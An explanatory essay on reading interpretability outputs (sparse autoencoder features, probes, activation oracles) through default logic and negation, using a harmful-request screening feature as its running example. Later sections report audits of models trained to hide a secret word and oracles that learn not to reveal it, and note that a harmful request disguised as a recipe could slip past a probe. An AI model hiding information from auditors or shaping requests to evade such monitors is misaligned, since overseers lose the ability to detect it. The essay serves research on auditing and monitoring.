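Under the original rules, each feature is specific. The completion adds coverage for the pair, so that every harmful request activates at least one of the two. Clark showed that every denial the system reaches follows logically from the completion. Jaffar et al. (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for programs whose rules each have one positive conclusion and no "not" among their conditions. An engineer who always infers "harmless" when both features are inactive is therefore relying on their joint coverage, even if the company's documentation lists only the two "if" rules.

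Several features together can cover a concept more easily than a single feature can. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmful requests, 100 of them about explosives. The general feature is inactive on 120 requests, 80 about explosives and 40 about other topics, so its sensitivity is 88%. If the explosives feature is active on 75 of those 80, the pair detects 955 requests, or 95.5%. Using both also causes more false alarms. If each feature is wrongly active on 1% of harmless prompts, the pair could be wrong on up to 2%.

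A reader can therefore handle an absorbed feature by adding either an exception or a rule. The exception "unless feature 1085 is active" stops them from wrongly concluding that "short" doesn't start with S. The rule "a word starts with S if feature 1085 is active" lets them conclude that it does. The rule is better when they know which feature has absorbed the content, but the exception is enough when they know only that the general feature is unreliable for that word.

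*Complete Knowledge Assumption* notes that the completion also makes any concept without rules false in every case. If the company's list has no feature for fraud, the completion absurdly implies that no prompt ever asks for help with fraud. Like the closed-world reading, the completion should apply only where someone vouches that the list is complete.

### When two defaults conflict

Two reasonable defaults can lead to opposite conclusions. In Reiter and Criscuolo's example, Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and John is both a Quaker and a Republican. Whichever rule we apply first blocks the other, so Reiter's logic allows two sets of beliefs about John. Reiter and Criscuolo think we should assume nothing about whether he is a pacifist.

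In other cases one default should clearly win. Adults are typically employed and full-time students typically are not, but if John is an adult full-time student, we assume he is not employed. *On the Comparison of Theories* (Poole, 1985) proposes a general principle of preferring the answer that rests on more specific knowledge. "Student" is more specific than "adult" because students are typically adults, but adults are typically not students.

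The same principle settles some conflicts between features. One default says that a prompt is harmless if the general feature is silent. Another says that a prompt is harmful if the general feature is silent and the explosives feature is active. The second applies to only some of the prompts that the first covers, so it is more specific and should win. Reiter and Criscuolo's repair would build this into the first rule by strengthening its consistency condition:

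silent(p) : M(explosives feature silent on p ∧ harmless(p)) / harmless(p)

Strengthening the consistency conditions in this way may leave no acceptable set of beliefs. At least one always exists if every rule's consistency condition is the same as its conclusion, so Reiter and Criscuolo prefer to keep that simpler form where they can.

Specificity can't decide between two defaults when neither group contains the other. Suppose the general feature is inactive on a prompt, but the prompt comes from an account that the company once suspended for abuse. The logic doesn't determine which default to follow. The engineer can ask a person to review the prompt, or collect past prompts that meet both descriptions and count the harmful ones. If people judge 30 out of 200 to be harmful, the engineer has a measured rate of 15% for the combination and no longer needs either default.

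A chain of defaults can fail even when no two of them conflict. Reiter and Criscuolo point out that high school dropouts are typically adults and adults are typically employed, but we shouldn't infer that dropouts are typically employed. Absorption fits this pattern. Requests about explosives are typically harmful, and harmful requests typically activate the general feature (88% of them in the example above), but the feature is active on only 20 of the 100 harmful requests about explosives.

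### Units that respond to "X or Y"

The closed-world rule can also fail when a unit is active. An example is the image neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If its label is accurate, the reader can record "there is a cat or a car" when the neuron is active. This record proves neither "there is a cat" nor "there is a car", so the closed-world rule adds "there is no cat" and "there is no car", which together contradict the record.

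Reiter used a statement of this form to show that adding the closed-world assumption can make a consistent database inconsistent. This is worse than a wrong answer, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. He also proved that consistent Horn databases, a large class, stay consistent under the assumption. A Horn database contains only statements with at most one positive part, such as "this text is French", "if feature 12 is active, the text is French" and "no text is both French and German".

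If every label names a single concept, the rules that lead from active features to concepts are Horn statements. A reader can then deny everything unrecorded without contradiction, though some of the denials may be false. This is a reason to prefer features with one meaning, apart from how easy they are to read. A reader can also avoid contradiction with the neuron's label by treating "cat or car" as one concept, but then can't conclude anything about cats alone from the neuron's output.

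If we rewrite the "or" as the rule "if the neuron is active and nothing shows a cat, there is a car", a system that uses negation as failure would infer a car. With the rule written the other way round, it would infer a cat. Suchenek and Sunderraman (1990), in *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases*, note that logic programs can treat logically equivalent statements differently in this way. Using both rules doesn't help, because, as Reiter shows, whichever conclusion the system draws first prevents the other. The answer would depend on the wording of the label or the order of the search, not on the picture.

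Jack Minker, a database researcher, proposed a more careful rule in 1982, the generalized closed world assumption. In Suchenek and Sunderraman's restatement, the system may add "not P" only if this doesn't allow it to prove any new positive statement. If the neuron is active and nothing else is on record, the rule gives these results:

| Proposed denial | New positive statement that would follow | Result |
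|---|---|---|
| There is no cat | There is a car | Left open |
| There is no car | There is a cat | Left open |
| There is no bicycle | None | Accepted |

You can also see this by listing the smallest sets of facts that would make the record true. One contains only a cat and the other only a car. The system can rule out a bicycle because it appears in neither set, but not the cat or the car, since each appears in one.

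Suchenek's stronger version applies the same test to compound statements. It accepts "there is not both a cat and a car", because adding that denial doesn't make any new positive statement provable. For the neuron this would be a mistake, since a photograph of a cat in front of a car could activate it too. Minker's version tests only single facts and leaves open whether both are present, so it is the safer choice for units with several meanings.

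The repair can take a lot of computation. Twenty active units, each with its own pair of possible meanings, allow 2²⁰ smallest sets, or about a million. In simple cases like this one, a reader can avoid listing them by leaving open both concepts in each unresolved "or" and denying the rest. Minker's rule removes the contradiction, but the denial of a bicycle can still be false.

### A default inside a model

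The defaults described so far are rules that a person uses to interpret features. A model's own computation can also contain something like a default. In 2025, researchers traced how features in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another and the model's answers. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could not find a definitive record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. Features that are active on any prompt in the chat format feed into this group, so the "can't answer" features appear to be on by default.

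Features for familiar people and known answers switch off the "can't answer" features. When the question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. Weakening those features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model produce words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

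Other interventions did not work as expected. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The circuit is therefore probably only part of the mechanism. Other researchers found independent support for its main idea. They identified directions for known and unknown entities in a model before chat training, and changing those directions affected whether the chat version declined to answer.

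The circuit can be read as the default rule "decline to answer, unless the subject is known". It can go wrong when a name is familiar but the answer isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline.

This default describes the model's behavior and is not a rule for interpreting an inactive feature. When the "known answer" features are inactive, the model tends to decline, but it may still have the information. To conclude that it doesn't, a reader would need evidence that these features are active whenever the model could answer correctly. One test is to suppress the "can't answer" features and see whether the model then answers correctly. It is also unsafe to conclude that the model has the answer because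 the "can't answer" features are inactive. They are normally active in a chat, so their inactivity is a sign that something has turned them off. In the Karpathy case, familiarity with the name seems to have weakened them even though the model had no correct answer.

Other models seem to have the opposite default. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model began its reply, they compared the highest-scoring token that would start an answer with the highest-scoring token that would start an admission of ignorance. The answering token scored at least as high on an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

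They traced the difference between the scores to a small share of each model's attention heads and other sublayers (median 5.2%). The parts that favour answering act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the result. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified tenfold the parts that favour answering, the model almost never abstained wrongly. Amplifying the parts that favour abstaining hardly reduced the number of unsupported answers, even at a thousandfold.

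In these models, answering looks like the default and abstaining like the exception, although Nguyen and colleagues don't describe it that way. The two results are compatible because they come from different models, and one concerns mainly unfamiliar names while the other covers questions with no definite answer and passages that lack the necessary information. But a reader can't assume, without testing, that a new model declines by default.

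### Declaring exceptions in advance

Any label is true if it allows enough exceptions. "This feature is active on harmful requests, except those on which it is inactive" is true of every feature in every dictionary. Finding a special reason for each miss after it happens is a less obvious way to do the same thing. Default logic doesn't prevent this, because "birds typically fly" remains acceptable however many flightless birds someone finds, so a critic could fairly call such a label unfalsifiable.

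The remedy is to state the exceptions before the test, without mentioning the feature's activity, and then count them. One later variant of default logic partly does this by limiting how often each rule may be wrong. For the company's general feature, a testable label could be "active on at least 95% of harmful requests, except requests about explosives".

In the earlier example, 900 of the harmful requests are not about explosives and the feature misses 40 of them, so its sensitivity outside the exception is 95.6%. The company should report this with the overall sensitivity of 88% and the 10% share of harmful requests that the exception covers. If the exceptions covered half of all harmful requests, the label could be just as accurate but of little use for screening.

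The claim can now fail a test. Suppose the company tries it on 100 new harmful requests that are not about explosives. If the true miss rate is 5%, the chance of ten or more misses is about 3%, so ten misses would be a good reason to reject the label.

The exception should be tested on new requests about explosives. If it is real, the feature should miss most of them, perhaps 40 out of 50. Adding an exception for the exact wording of each of the 40 misses that the explosives exception doesn't explain would raise sensitivity outside the exceptions to 100% on the old requests. But new requests would seldom repeat those words, so the feature would still miss about 4% of them.

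## Telling "no sign of X" apart from "a sign that X is absent"

All three engineers reason from the fact that the "harmful request" feature did not activate. They have no evidence that the prompt is harmful, but they also have no evidence that it is harmless. Even a default rule with well-chosen exceptions starts from missing evidence. Logicians use separate symbols for "X has not been shown" and "X is false", and some units in neural networks do provide evidence that something is absent.

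### Two negations at a railway crossing

In 1991 Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz added a second kind of negation to logic programs. With the older kind, default negation (Clark's negation as failure), "not p" holds when the program can't derive p. The new kind, explicit negation, is written ¬p and holds only when the program can derive that p is false.

*Answer Set Programming* (2009), an introduction to languages of this kind, explains the difference with an example from the AI pioneer John McCarthy. An agent at a railway crossing should cross if no train is approaching. There are two ways to write this as a rule:

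cross ← not train

cross ← ¬train

Under the first rule, the agent crosses if nothing she knows implies that a train is coming, while under the second she must first prove that none is coming. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) suggests that the proof could come from track sensors that confirm the line is clear. If those sensors lose power, the agent has no information about trains, so she crosses under the first rule and waits under the second.

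In *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, Lierler (2024) quotes Gelfond and Lifschitz's explanation of their programs. A well-behaved program answers "yes" to a question about p if it derives p, "no" if it derives ¬p, and "unknown" if it derives neither. One of their examples has a single rule, ¬q ← not p. The program answers "unknown" about p, because no rule derives p or ¬p, and "no" about q.

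So a program can turn missing evidence into a definite "no", but only if someone writes a rule that does this. For a single statement p, the closed-world reading is the rule ¬p ← not p, and once a program includes it, the two negations of p are interchangeable in other rules. Carrying this over to features is again an inference beyond the logicians' work. The first engineer's reading becomes one line:

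¬harmful ← not active

The second engineer leaves this line out and gets "unknown". The program can't derive the line from other rules, because its rules work in one direction only. In ordinary logic, q follows from ¬p and the rule p ← ¬q, but in these programs it doesn't. So an engineer who writes the coverage claim "active ← harmful" still can't derive "harmless" from an inactive feature without adding a separate rule.

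An agent with three possible answers can respond differently to each. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates* (Slota, Baláž and Leite, 2014) gives the example of an agent at a railway crossing. She crosses if she has evidence that no train is coming, waits if she has evidence that one is, and listens if she has neither. When a train has just passed, she should delete "train" from her beliefs but not add ¬train, because adding it would make her cross without listening, and a second train could hit her. Similarly, if a "harmful request" feature is active on a user's first message and inactive on the second, the answer for the second message should go back to "unknown", not to "harmless".

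Slota and colleagues also describe a case where one sensor reports p and another reports ¬p. The program then has no consistent set of conclusions, so its users can tell that a sensor is faulty. Default negation can't reveal such a conflict, because the lack of a report from one sensor doesn't contradict a report from the other.

Waiting for explicit evidence that a prompt is harmless means that people have to review many harmless prompts. In the earlier example with 100 harmful prompts in 1,000, the feature is inactive on 941 prompts, 50 of them harmful. Suppose the company also has a unit that is active on 80% of harmless prompts and 2% of harmful ones. If the company lets through only the prompts that activate this unit, 722 get through, 2 of them harmful. But people have to review the other 278, and 180 of those are harmless.

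A sign that X is absent can come from a feature for a concept that excludes X. If a feature for French text is active and no text in the collection is both French and German, the text isn't German. This works less well for harm, since a request for a pancake recipe can end with a request for help with fraud. The other possible source is a unit whose activation falls when X is present.

### How a neuron can register that something is missing

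*What is Missing?* defines such units by what happens when someone changes the input. A neuron encodes the absence of concept X in the context of an input if adding X to that input lowers the neuron's activation a:

a(input with X) < a(input without X)

The paper also shows how to build such a neuron. It needs a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects X, and a source of positive input to keep it active when X is missing. One of the paper's examples is telling an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel. Suppose a neuron adds the output of a detector for the setter's coat and subtracts the output of a detector for the spaniel's snout. If each detector outputs 1 or 0, the results are:

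| Setter's coat | Spaniel's snout | Value before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | absent | 1 | 1 |
| present | present | 0 | 0 |
| absent | absent | 0 | 0 |
| absent | present | −1 | 0 |

This neuron is active only when there is no spaniel's snout in the image. It may be silent because there is a snout, or just because there is no setter's coat. The positive input can also come from a constant offset or from an average over the previous layer. If a constant offset of 1 replaced the coat detector, the neuron would be active exactly when the snout is missing.

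The last three rows of the table have different values before ReLU, but the output is zero in all of them. A researcher who records only outputs therefore can't tell an input that suppresses the neuron from one that fails to activate it. The model's later layers also receive the same zero from the neuron in both cases.

Top-activating images don't reveal the suppression either, because they all come from the first row and so show setters' coats and no spaniels' snouts. Someone who labels the neuron from these images will write "setter's coat". Attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to an output, also miss the suppression, because a missing snout has no pixels to highlight.

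*What is Missing?* proposes two changes. Researchers can look for the inputs that give the lowest value before ReLU, and they can calculate attributions for a class on images of other classes, where the suppressing concept is likely to occur. The paper tests both on a small hand-built network modelled on a motion detector in flies, which subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion. Standard methods showed only the rightward motion that activates the output, while both modified methods showed the leftward motion that suppresses it.

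A network can also learn this arrangement by itself. The researchers trained a two-layer network to report whether an image contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from red and blue pixels and a negative weight from green ones. The output for "green pixel" learned the opposite weights, so red pixels suppressed it even though they didn't help distinguish the two classes. A concept can therefore suppress a unit without being relevant to the unit's task.

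### Testing for suppression with inserted patches

To look for encoded absences in ordinary image classifiers, the researchers studied the last layer before the classification step in three networks. For each unit in that layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a random corner of each, and measured the activation again. The averages were:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Patch that activates the unit least | Patch that activates the unit most |
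|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Any pasted patch makes an image look unnatural, which could lower the activation by itself, so the random patches serve as a control. In VGG19 they lowered the average activation by 10%, while the least-activating patches lowered it by 68%. A patch that only failed to activate the unit should have had about the same effect as a random one, so the least-activating patches must contain something that suppresses the unit. The effect is less clear in ViT-B/16, where even the most activating patches slightly lowered the average.

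The average of 0.94 in VGG19 also shows that many units stay active when a suppressing patch is present. The definition requires X only to lower a unit's activation, not to switch it off. So to use such a unit as evidence that X is absent, one has to measure how often it is active with and without X. In the example of the 1,000 prompts, the unit was active on 2% of the harmful prompts and 80% of the others, so the odds of harm fall by a factor of 40 when it is active. When it is inactive, the probability of harm rises from 10% to 35%.

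An earlier method, by Mu and Andreas (2020), also produces labels that contain "not". It searches for the logical formula, such as "A and not B", that best matches the image regions where a neuron is active. *What is Missing?* tested whether B suppresses these neurons by pasting patches of B into images. The VGG19 units whose formulas contained "not" had an average activation of 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with patches of B. In ResNet-50, the average was 0.15 with both.

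The "not" in these labels therefore describes where the neuron is inactive, not why. A neuron that ignores B can get the label "A and not B" if its active regions rarely overlap with B. Anyone who concludes from this label that the neuron detects the absence of B is confusing the two kinds of negation.

The researchers also looked at which concepts suppress units that matter for a particular class. In their examples from ResNet-50, features of one dog breed suppress a unit that helps the model recognise a similar breed. Leonberger features, for instance, suppress a unit that helps it recognise Border collies. They report this as a recurring pattern, but they judged it by looking at images and did not count how often it occurs.

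All these experiments used image models, and the paper leaves language models to future work. Its definition applies to directions as well as neurons, so one could use it on a sparse autoencoder by searching for texts that give a feature its lowest value before ReLU. However, training a ReLU autoencoder doesn't directly adjust values below zero, so a very low value may mean little. A better test would be to add the concept to texts on which the feature is active and see whether the feature's output falls.

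### A bias that depends on a missing object

In one example from the same paper, overlooking an encoded absence leads to wrong diagnoses. In a public collection of skin lesion photographs, colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to rely on the patch instead of the lesion. The researchers made this bias complete by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones.

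They trained one model without any correction. For a second model, they used an existing remedy, which penalises the model during training if the patch contributes to the "benign" output. This addresses the rule "patch, so benign" but not the rule "no patch, so malignant". For a third model, they added a penalty for any influence of the patch on the "malignant" output. Average accuracy over five runs was:

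| Correction | Patches on benign images | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Presence of the patch | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

On images without patches, the uncorrected model correctly classified 99% of malignant lesions but only 4% of benign ones. It had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of cancer. The second penalty roughly doubled the computation needed for training, but it raised accuracy on these images to 0.81, the same as for a model trained without the bias.

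The paper concludes from this that its method removes the bias, but the results for malignant lesions suggest otherwise. The third model recognised 88% of them without a patch and only 43% with one. Part of this drop could be because patches are unfamiliar in such images, but the model probably still treats a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign.

### What a negative result from a probe means

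Methods for reading activations differ in what they produce when X is absent, and in whether their training included examples labelled as lacking X:

| Method | Negative result | Labelled examples without X |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature | An output of zero | No |
| Probe | A score below the threshold | Yes |
| Language model that answers questions about activations | "No" | Only for the questions in its training data |
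| Language model that describes activations | No mention of X | No |

A probe is the best candidate for a method that gives an explicit "no", but it can also output "no" by default. Suppose a probe for harmful requests calculates the score 4h − 3g − 1, where h is the strength of content typical of the harmful training examples and g is the strength of content typical of the harmless ones. It labels a prompt harmful if the score is above zero.

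A prompt with g = 1 and h = 0 scores −4 because the probe detects evidence that the request is harmless. In a prompt written in an unfamiliar style, the probe may detect no evidence either way. That prompt scores −1, and the probe labels it harmless too. A second threshold would separate the two cases by counting scores below −2 as "no" and scores between −2 and 0 as "unknown". The engineer would have to choose that threshold using labelled prompts, including some of unfamiliar kinds.

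Unrepresentative training examples can also cancel out harmful content that the probe does detect. If most of the harmless training prompts were recipes, g may measure how much a prompt resembles a recipe. Instructions for making a poison, written as a recipe, could then have h = 1 and g = 1, so they would score 0 and pass as harmless.

### Asking a language model about activations

Researchers have also trained language models to answer questions in ordinary language about a model's activations, a task Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024 as LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of four models to do this. An activation oracle receives activations from the model under study along with a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" Its roughly one million training examples included yes-or-no questions made from seven labelled datasets,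 questions about system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), and tasks in predicting nearby text.

The activations enter the oracle at placeholder tokens. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v the activation under study, the oracle continues with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The added part always has the same length as h, however small v is, so the oracle never receives an input that means "nothing here". If researchers feed it the difference between two models' activations, a tiny difference is added at the same length as a large one.

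Karvonen and colleagues found that their best oracles matched or beat all earlier methods on three of four auditing tasks. In one task, the model under study had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Because every model in this task had a secret, the results show how often an oracle finds a secret that exists but can't show how often it correctly reports that there is none.

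*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50. If a test set has equal numbers of both cases, that accuracy means the oracle answers "No" equally often whether the true answer is yes or no, so its "No" isn't evidence either way. An oracle that always answered "No" would be right whenever the true answer was no, so a low error rate on those questions doesn't show that its "No" is evidence.

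The oracle's output still contained useful information. Bauer and colleagues compared its scores for the tokens "Yes" and "No" instead of taking the higher-scoring token as the answer. In 83% of pairs of one sycophantic and one ordinary case, the oracle leaned more towards "Yes" on the sycophantic case. An engineer could use this difference by choosing a new threshold on labelled examples, but would then need labelled negatives for each new question, as with a probe. The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained on specific tasks matched probes but never clearly beat them.

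Published error rates for questions whose true answer is "no" are rare. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post from March 2026, reports one. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete problem and one lacking necessary information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They took 54 neutral phrases from a model's reasoning about these problems, such as "That means we only need to", which occurred with both kinds of problem. They gave an oracle the activations from these phrases and tested whether it could tell that information was missing.

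When nothing was missing, the oracle reported missing information 59% of the time. It gave the same classification for the complete and the incomplete problem in 53 of the 54 cases, so neither answer was useful evidence about whether anything was missing. The activations at such short phrases may not have contained that information, but then the right answer would have been "unknown".

This oracle was biased towards "yes", while those of Bauer and colleagues were biased towards "no", so the same correction won't work for all of them. Researchers have to measure the error rate separately for each question, using activations from inputs with X and inputs without it.

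Asking an oracle the same question several times can give it a way to answer "unknown". In the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers for each item and kept only the items on which at least 80% agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items passed the filter. For the rest, the lack of agreement is not evidence about which word the model is hiding.

### When a description leaves something out

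An engineer can ask an oracle "What is the model thinking about?" without naming X, then check whether the answer mentions X. If it doesn't, the result is default negation, because the oracle was never asked to rule X out. The omission is evidence that X is absent only to the extent that the oracle would have mentioned X if it were there.

The secret-word task shows how weak this evidence can be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the secret is "moon". An oracle that names the right word 21% of the time will fail to say "moon" 79% of the time when "moon" is the secret. If it also hardly ever says "moon" when the secret is something else, its failure to say the word multiplies the odds by only about 0.79, which lowers the probability from 50% to 44%. The question in this task asked directly for the secret, and a general description, which has room for many other topics, may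 be even less likely to include the word.

Vague descriptions are even harder to interpret. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, another language model judged 49.4% of 77 answers to be vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is working through a problem" fits almost any content, so the fact that it doesn't mention X is no evidence that X is absent.

An oracle can also leave out something it has detected. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes models that researchers trained to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". The researchers then trained an oracle on each model's activations, as an auditor might do with a suspect model. These oracles rarely named the word their own model was hiding, although they could still name other words. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a model that hid "leaf" reported "moon" but not "leaf".

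The information did reach these oracles, because a probe on an oracle's own activations could still recover the hidden word. Removing some of the changes that training had made to the oracle's middle layers also partly restored its ability to name the word. The oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers, so an auditor couldn't have used their uncertainty as a warning. Oracles trained on the original model, before it learned to hide anything, did much better, so an auditor with access to an earlier version of a suspicious model should train the oracle on that version. The experiment used artificial secrets and a single base model, Qwen3-8B.

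## Whether a dictionary of features gives a fixed vocabulary

Choosing between the closed-world, open-world and default readings assumes that "harmful request" is one item in a fixed list of concepts. A database has such a list because its designers choose the tables and the staff enter the names, but an autoencoder learns its list in training, and another training run can produce a different one.

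### Unique names and domain closure

The closed-world assumption relies on two others, which *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) lists alongside it. The *unique name assumption* is that different names stand for different individuals. The *domain closure assumption* is that the only individuals that exist are those in the database.

Without these assumptions, a closed-world reading of Reiter's school example can give false conclusions. The table lists a and b as the teachers of student B, so on the closed-world reading, c does not teach B. That is false if "b" and "c" are two names for one person. The table also lists only a as a teacher of student A, but "nobody but a teaches A" follows only if the school has no fifth teacher missing from the table. Some systems don't assume that different names refer to different things. OWL, the standard language for describing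 concepts on the Semantic Web, lets users declare whether two names refer to the same thing.

We can apply these assumptions to features by treating the labels as names and the model's concepts as the things they name, though this is again an inference beyond Reiter's work. The unique names assumption then requires that no two labels stand for the same concept, and domain closure requires that every concept in the model has a feature. Feature 1085 is already a problem for unique names, because its label is "short" but it also carries part of "starts with S".

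### Training the same autoencoder twice

The features in a dictionary depend partly on the seed, the number that determines an autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B and found that different seeds shared only 30% of their features. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders. If a dictionary were the model's own list of concepts, a new seed should change only the order of the features.

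Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured it for individual features. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared designs, each with 16,384 features:

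| Design | Active features per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

Longer training did not remove the problem. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the top-k features were still unstable.

The unstable features matter less than you might expect from their number. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features from different runs also lay in much the same region of activation space. Two runs can find the same plane but choose different pairs of directions within it, just as positions on a map can be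 described using north and east or northeast and southeast. In a test with artificial data, 20 of 100 concepts shared a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

A feature for a common concept will therefore probably reappear after retraining, while one for a rare kind of harmful request is less likely to. Even when a feature reappears, the company should measure its sensitivity again, because two features with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart and may be active on different prompts. The company could also pool features from several runs and keep those that recur most often. Dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues built this way explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones.

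### Dictionaries of different sizes and designs

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test completeness, they moved features between GPT-2 autoencoders with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one made the reconstruction worse if the smaller one already covered that content, because the content was then counted twice. Many features improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary had been missing content. Domain closure therefore fails for these smaller dictionaries, and nobody has shown at what size it would hold.

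A larger dictionary can replace a smaller one's features as well as add to them. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and it broke an "Einstein" feature down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". To explain how such combinations arise, they describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. With nine features, a larger dictionary can have one for each combination, and a blue square then activates only one.

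Both dictionaries reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly. If the six original directions have length 1 and are at right angles, a blue square produces a total output of 2 in the small dictionary and √2, or about 1.41, in the large one, so the sparsity penalty favours the large one. But the large dictionary has no single feature for "blue", only the information that an input is a "blue square, blue circle or blue triangle". With enough features, a dictionary could even have one for every input in its training data, and it would then reconstruct them all without explaining any of them.

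The design also affects which concepts a dictionary can contain. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues showed in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that each design assumes concepts have a particular geometry. In a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder, a feature is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. If a model represented temperature along one direction, a single feature could pick out "above 30°C" but not "between 15 and 20°C".

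A top-k autoencoder assumes that concepts differ in angle and, because k is fixed, that each takes up the same number of dimensions. Real concepts seem to vary in how many they need. Truth may need only one dimension, while the days of the week form a circle, which needs two. In experiments with artificial data and real activations, autoencoders missed concepts that did not fit their assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that autoencoder designs are not interchangeable.

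### Why training has no single answer

These differences matter more because training often has many equally good answers, rather than one best answer that some runs miss. Suppose two features have the same direction. Outputs of 1 and 0 then give the same reconstruction as outputs of 0.5 and 0.5. The sparsity penalty is also the same, because it depends only on the sum of the outputs.

Even a fixed dictionary can describe one activation in several ways. Take activations with only two numbers and features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), ignoring the usual scaling to length 1. The activation (2, 1) then has two exact descriptions:

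(2, 1) = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(2, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1)

Both descriptions use two features, but the feature for (0, 1) is active in only one of them. When it is inactive, we can infer which description the encoder used, but nothing else about the activation.

This cannot happen if the dictionary's spark is large enough. The spark is the smallest number of the dictionary's directions that can cancel out in a weighted sum. If an activation had two descriptions with at most m active features each, subtracting one from the other would give at most 2m directions that cancel out, which is impossible if the spark is above 2m. In the example, m is 2 and the spark is only 3, so the condition fails. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that a top-k autoencoder meets the condition if it uses exactly k features and reconstructs every activation without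 error. Its features are then unique apart from order and scale. Real autoencoders don't meet the proof's assumptions, because they always leave some reconstruction error.

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. They also trained top-k autoencoders with different seeds on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and matched their features. The directions of matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the intersection over union of the active features was only 0.40. Each autoencoder activated 40 features per token, so two autoencoders shared about 23 of them. Allowing features to have negative outputs raised the intersection over union to 0.63.

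### Good scores without learned concepts

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations and how well labels fit its features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these measures on models that had learned little or nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the input. In another they used the model as it was before training. As a control, they ran a trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token appeared.

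They trained top-k autoencoders on 100 million tokens, with 32 active features per token, and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In smaller models, the trained version had a clearer advantage.

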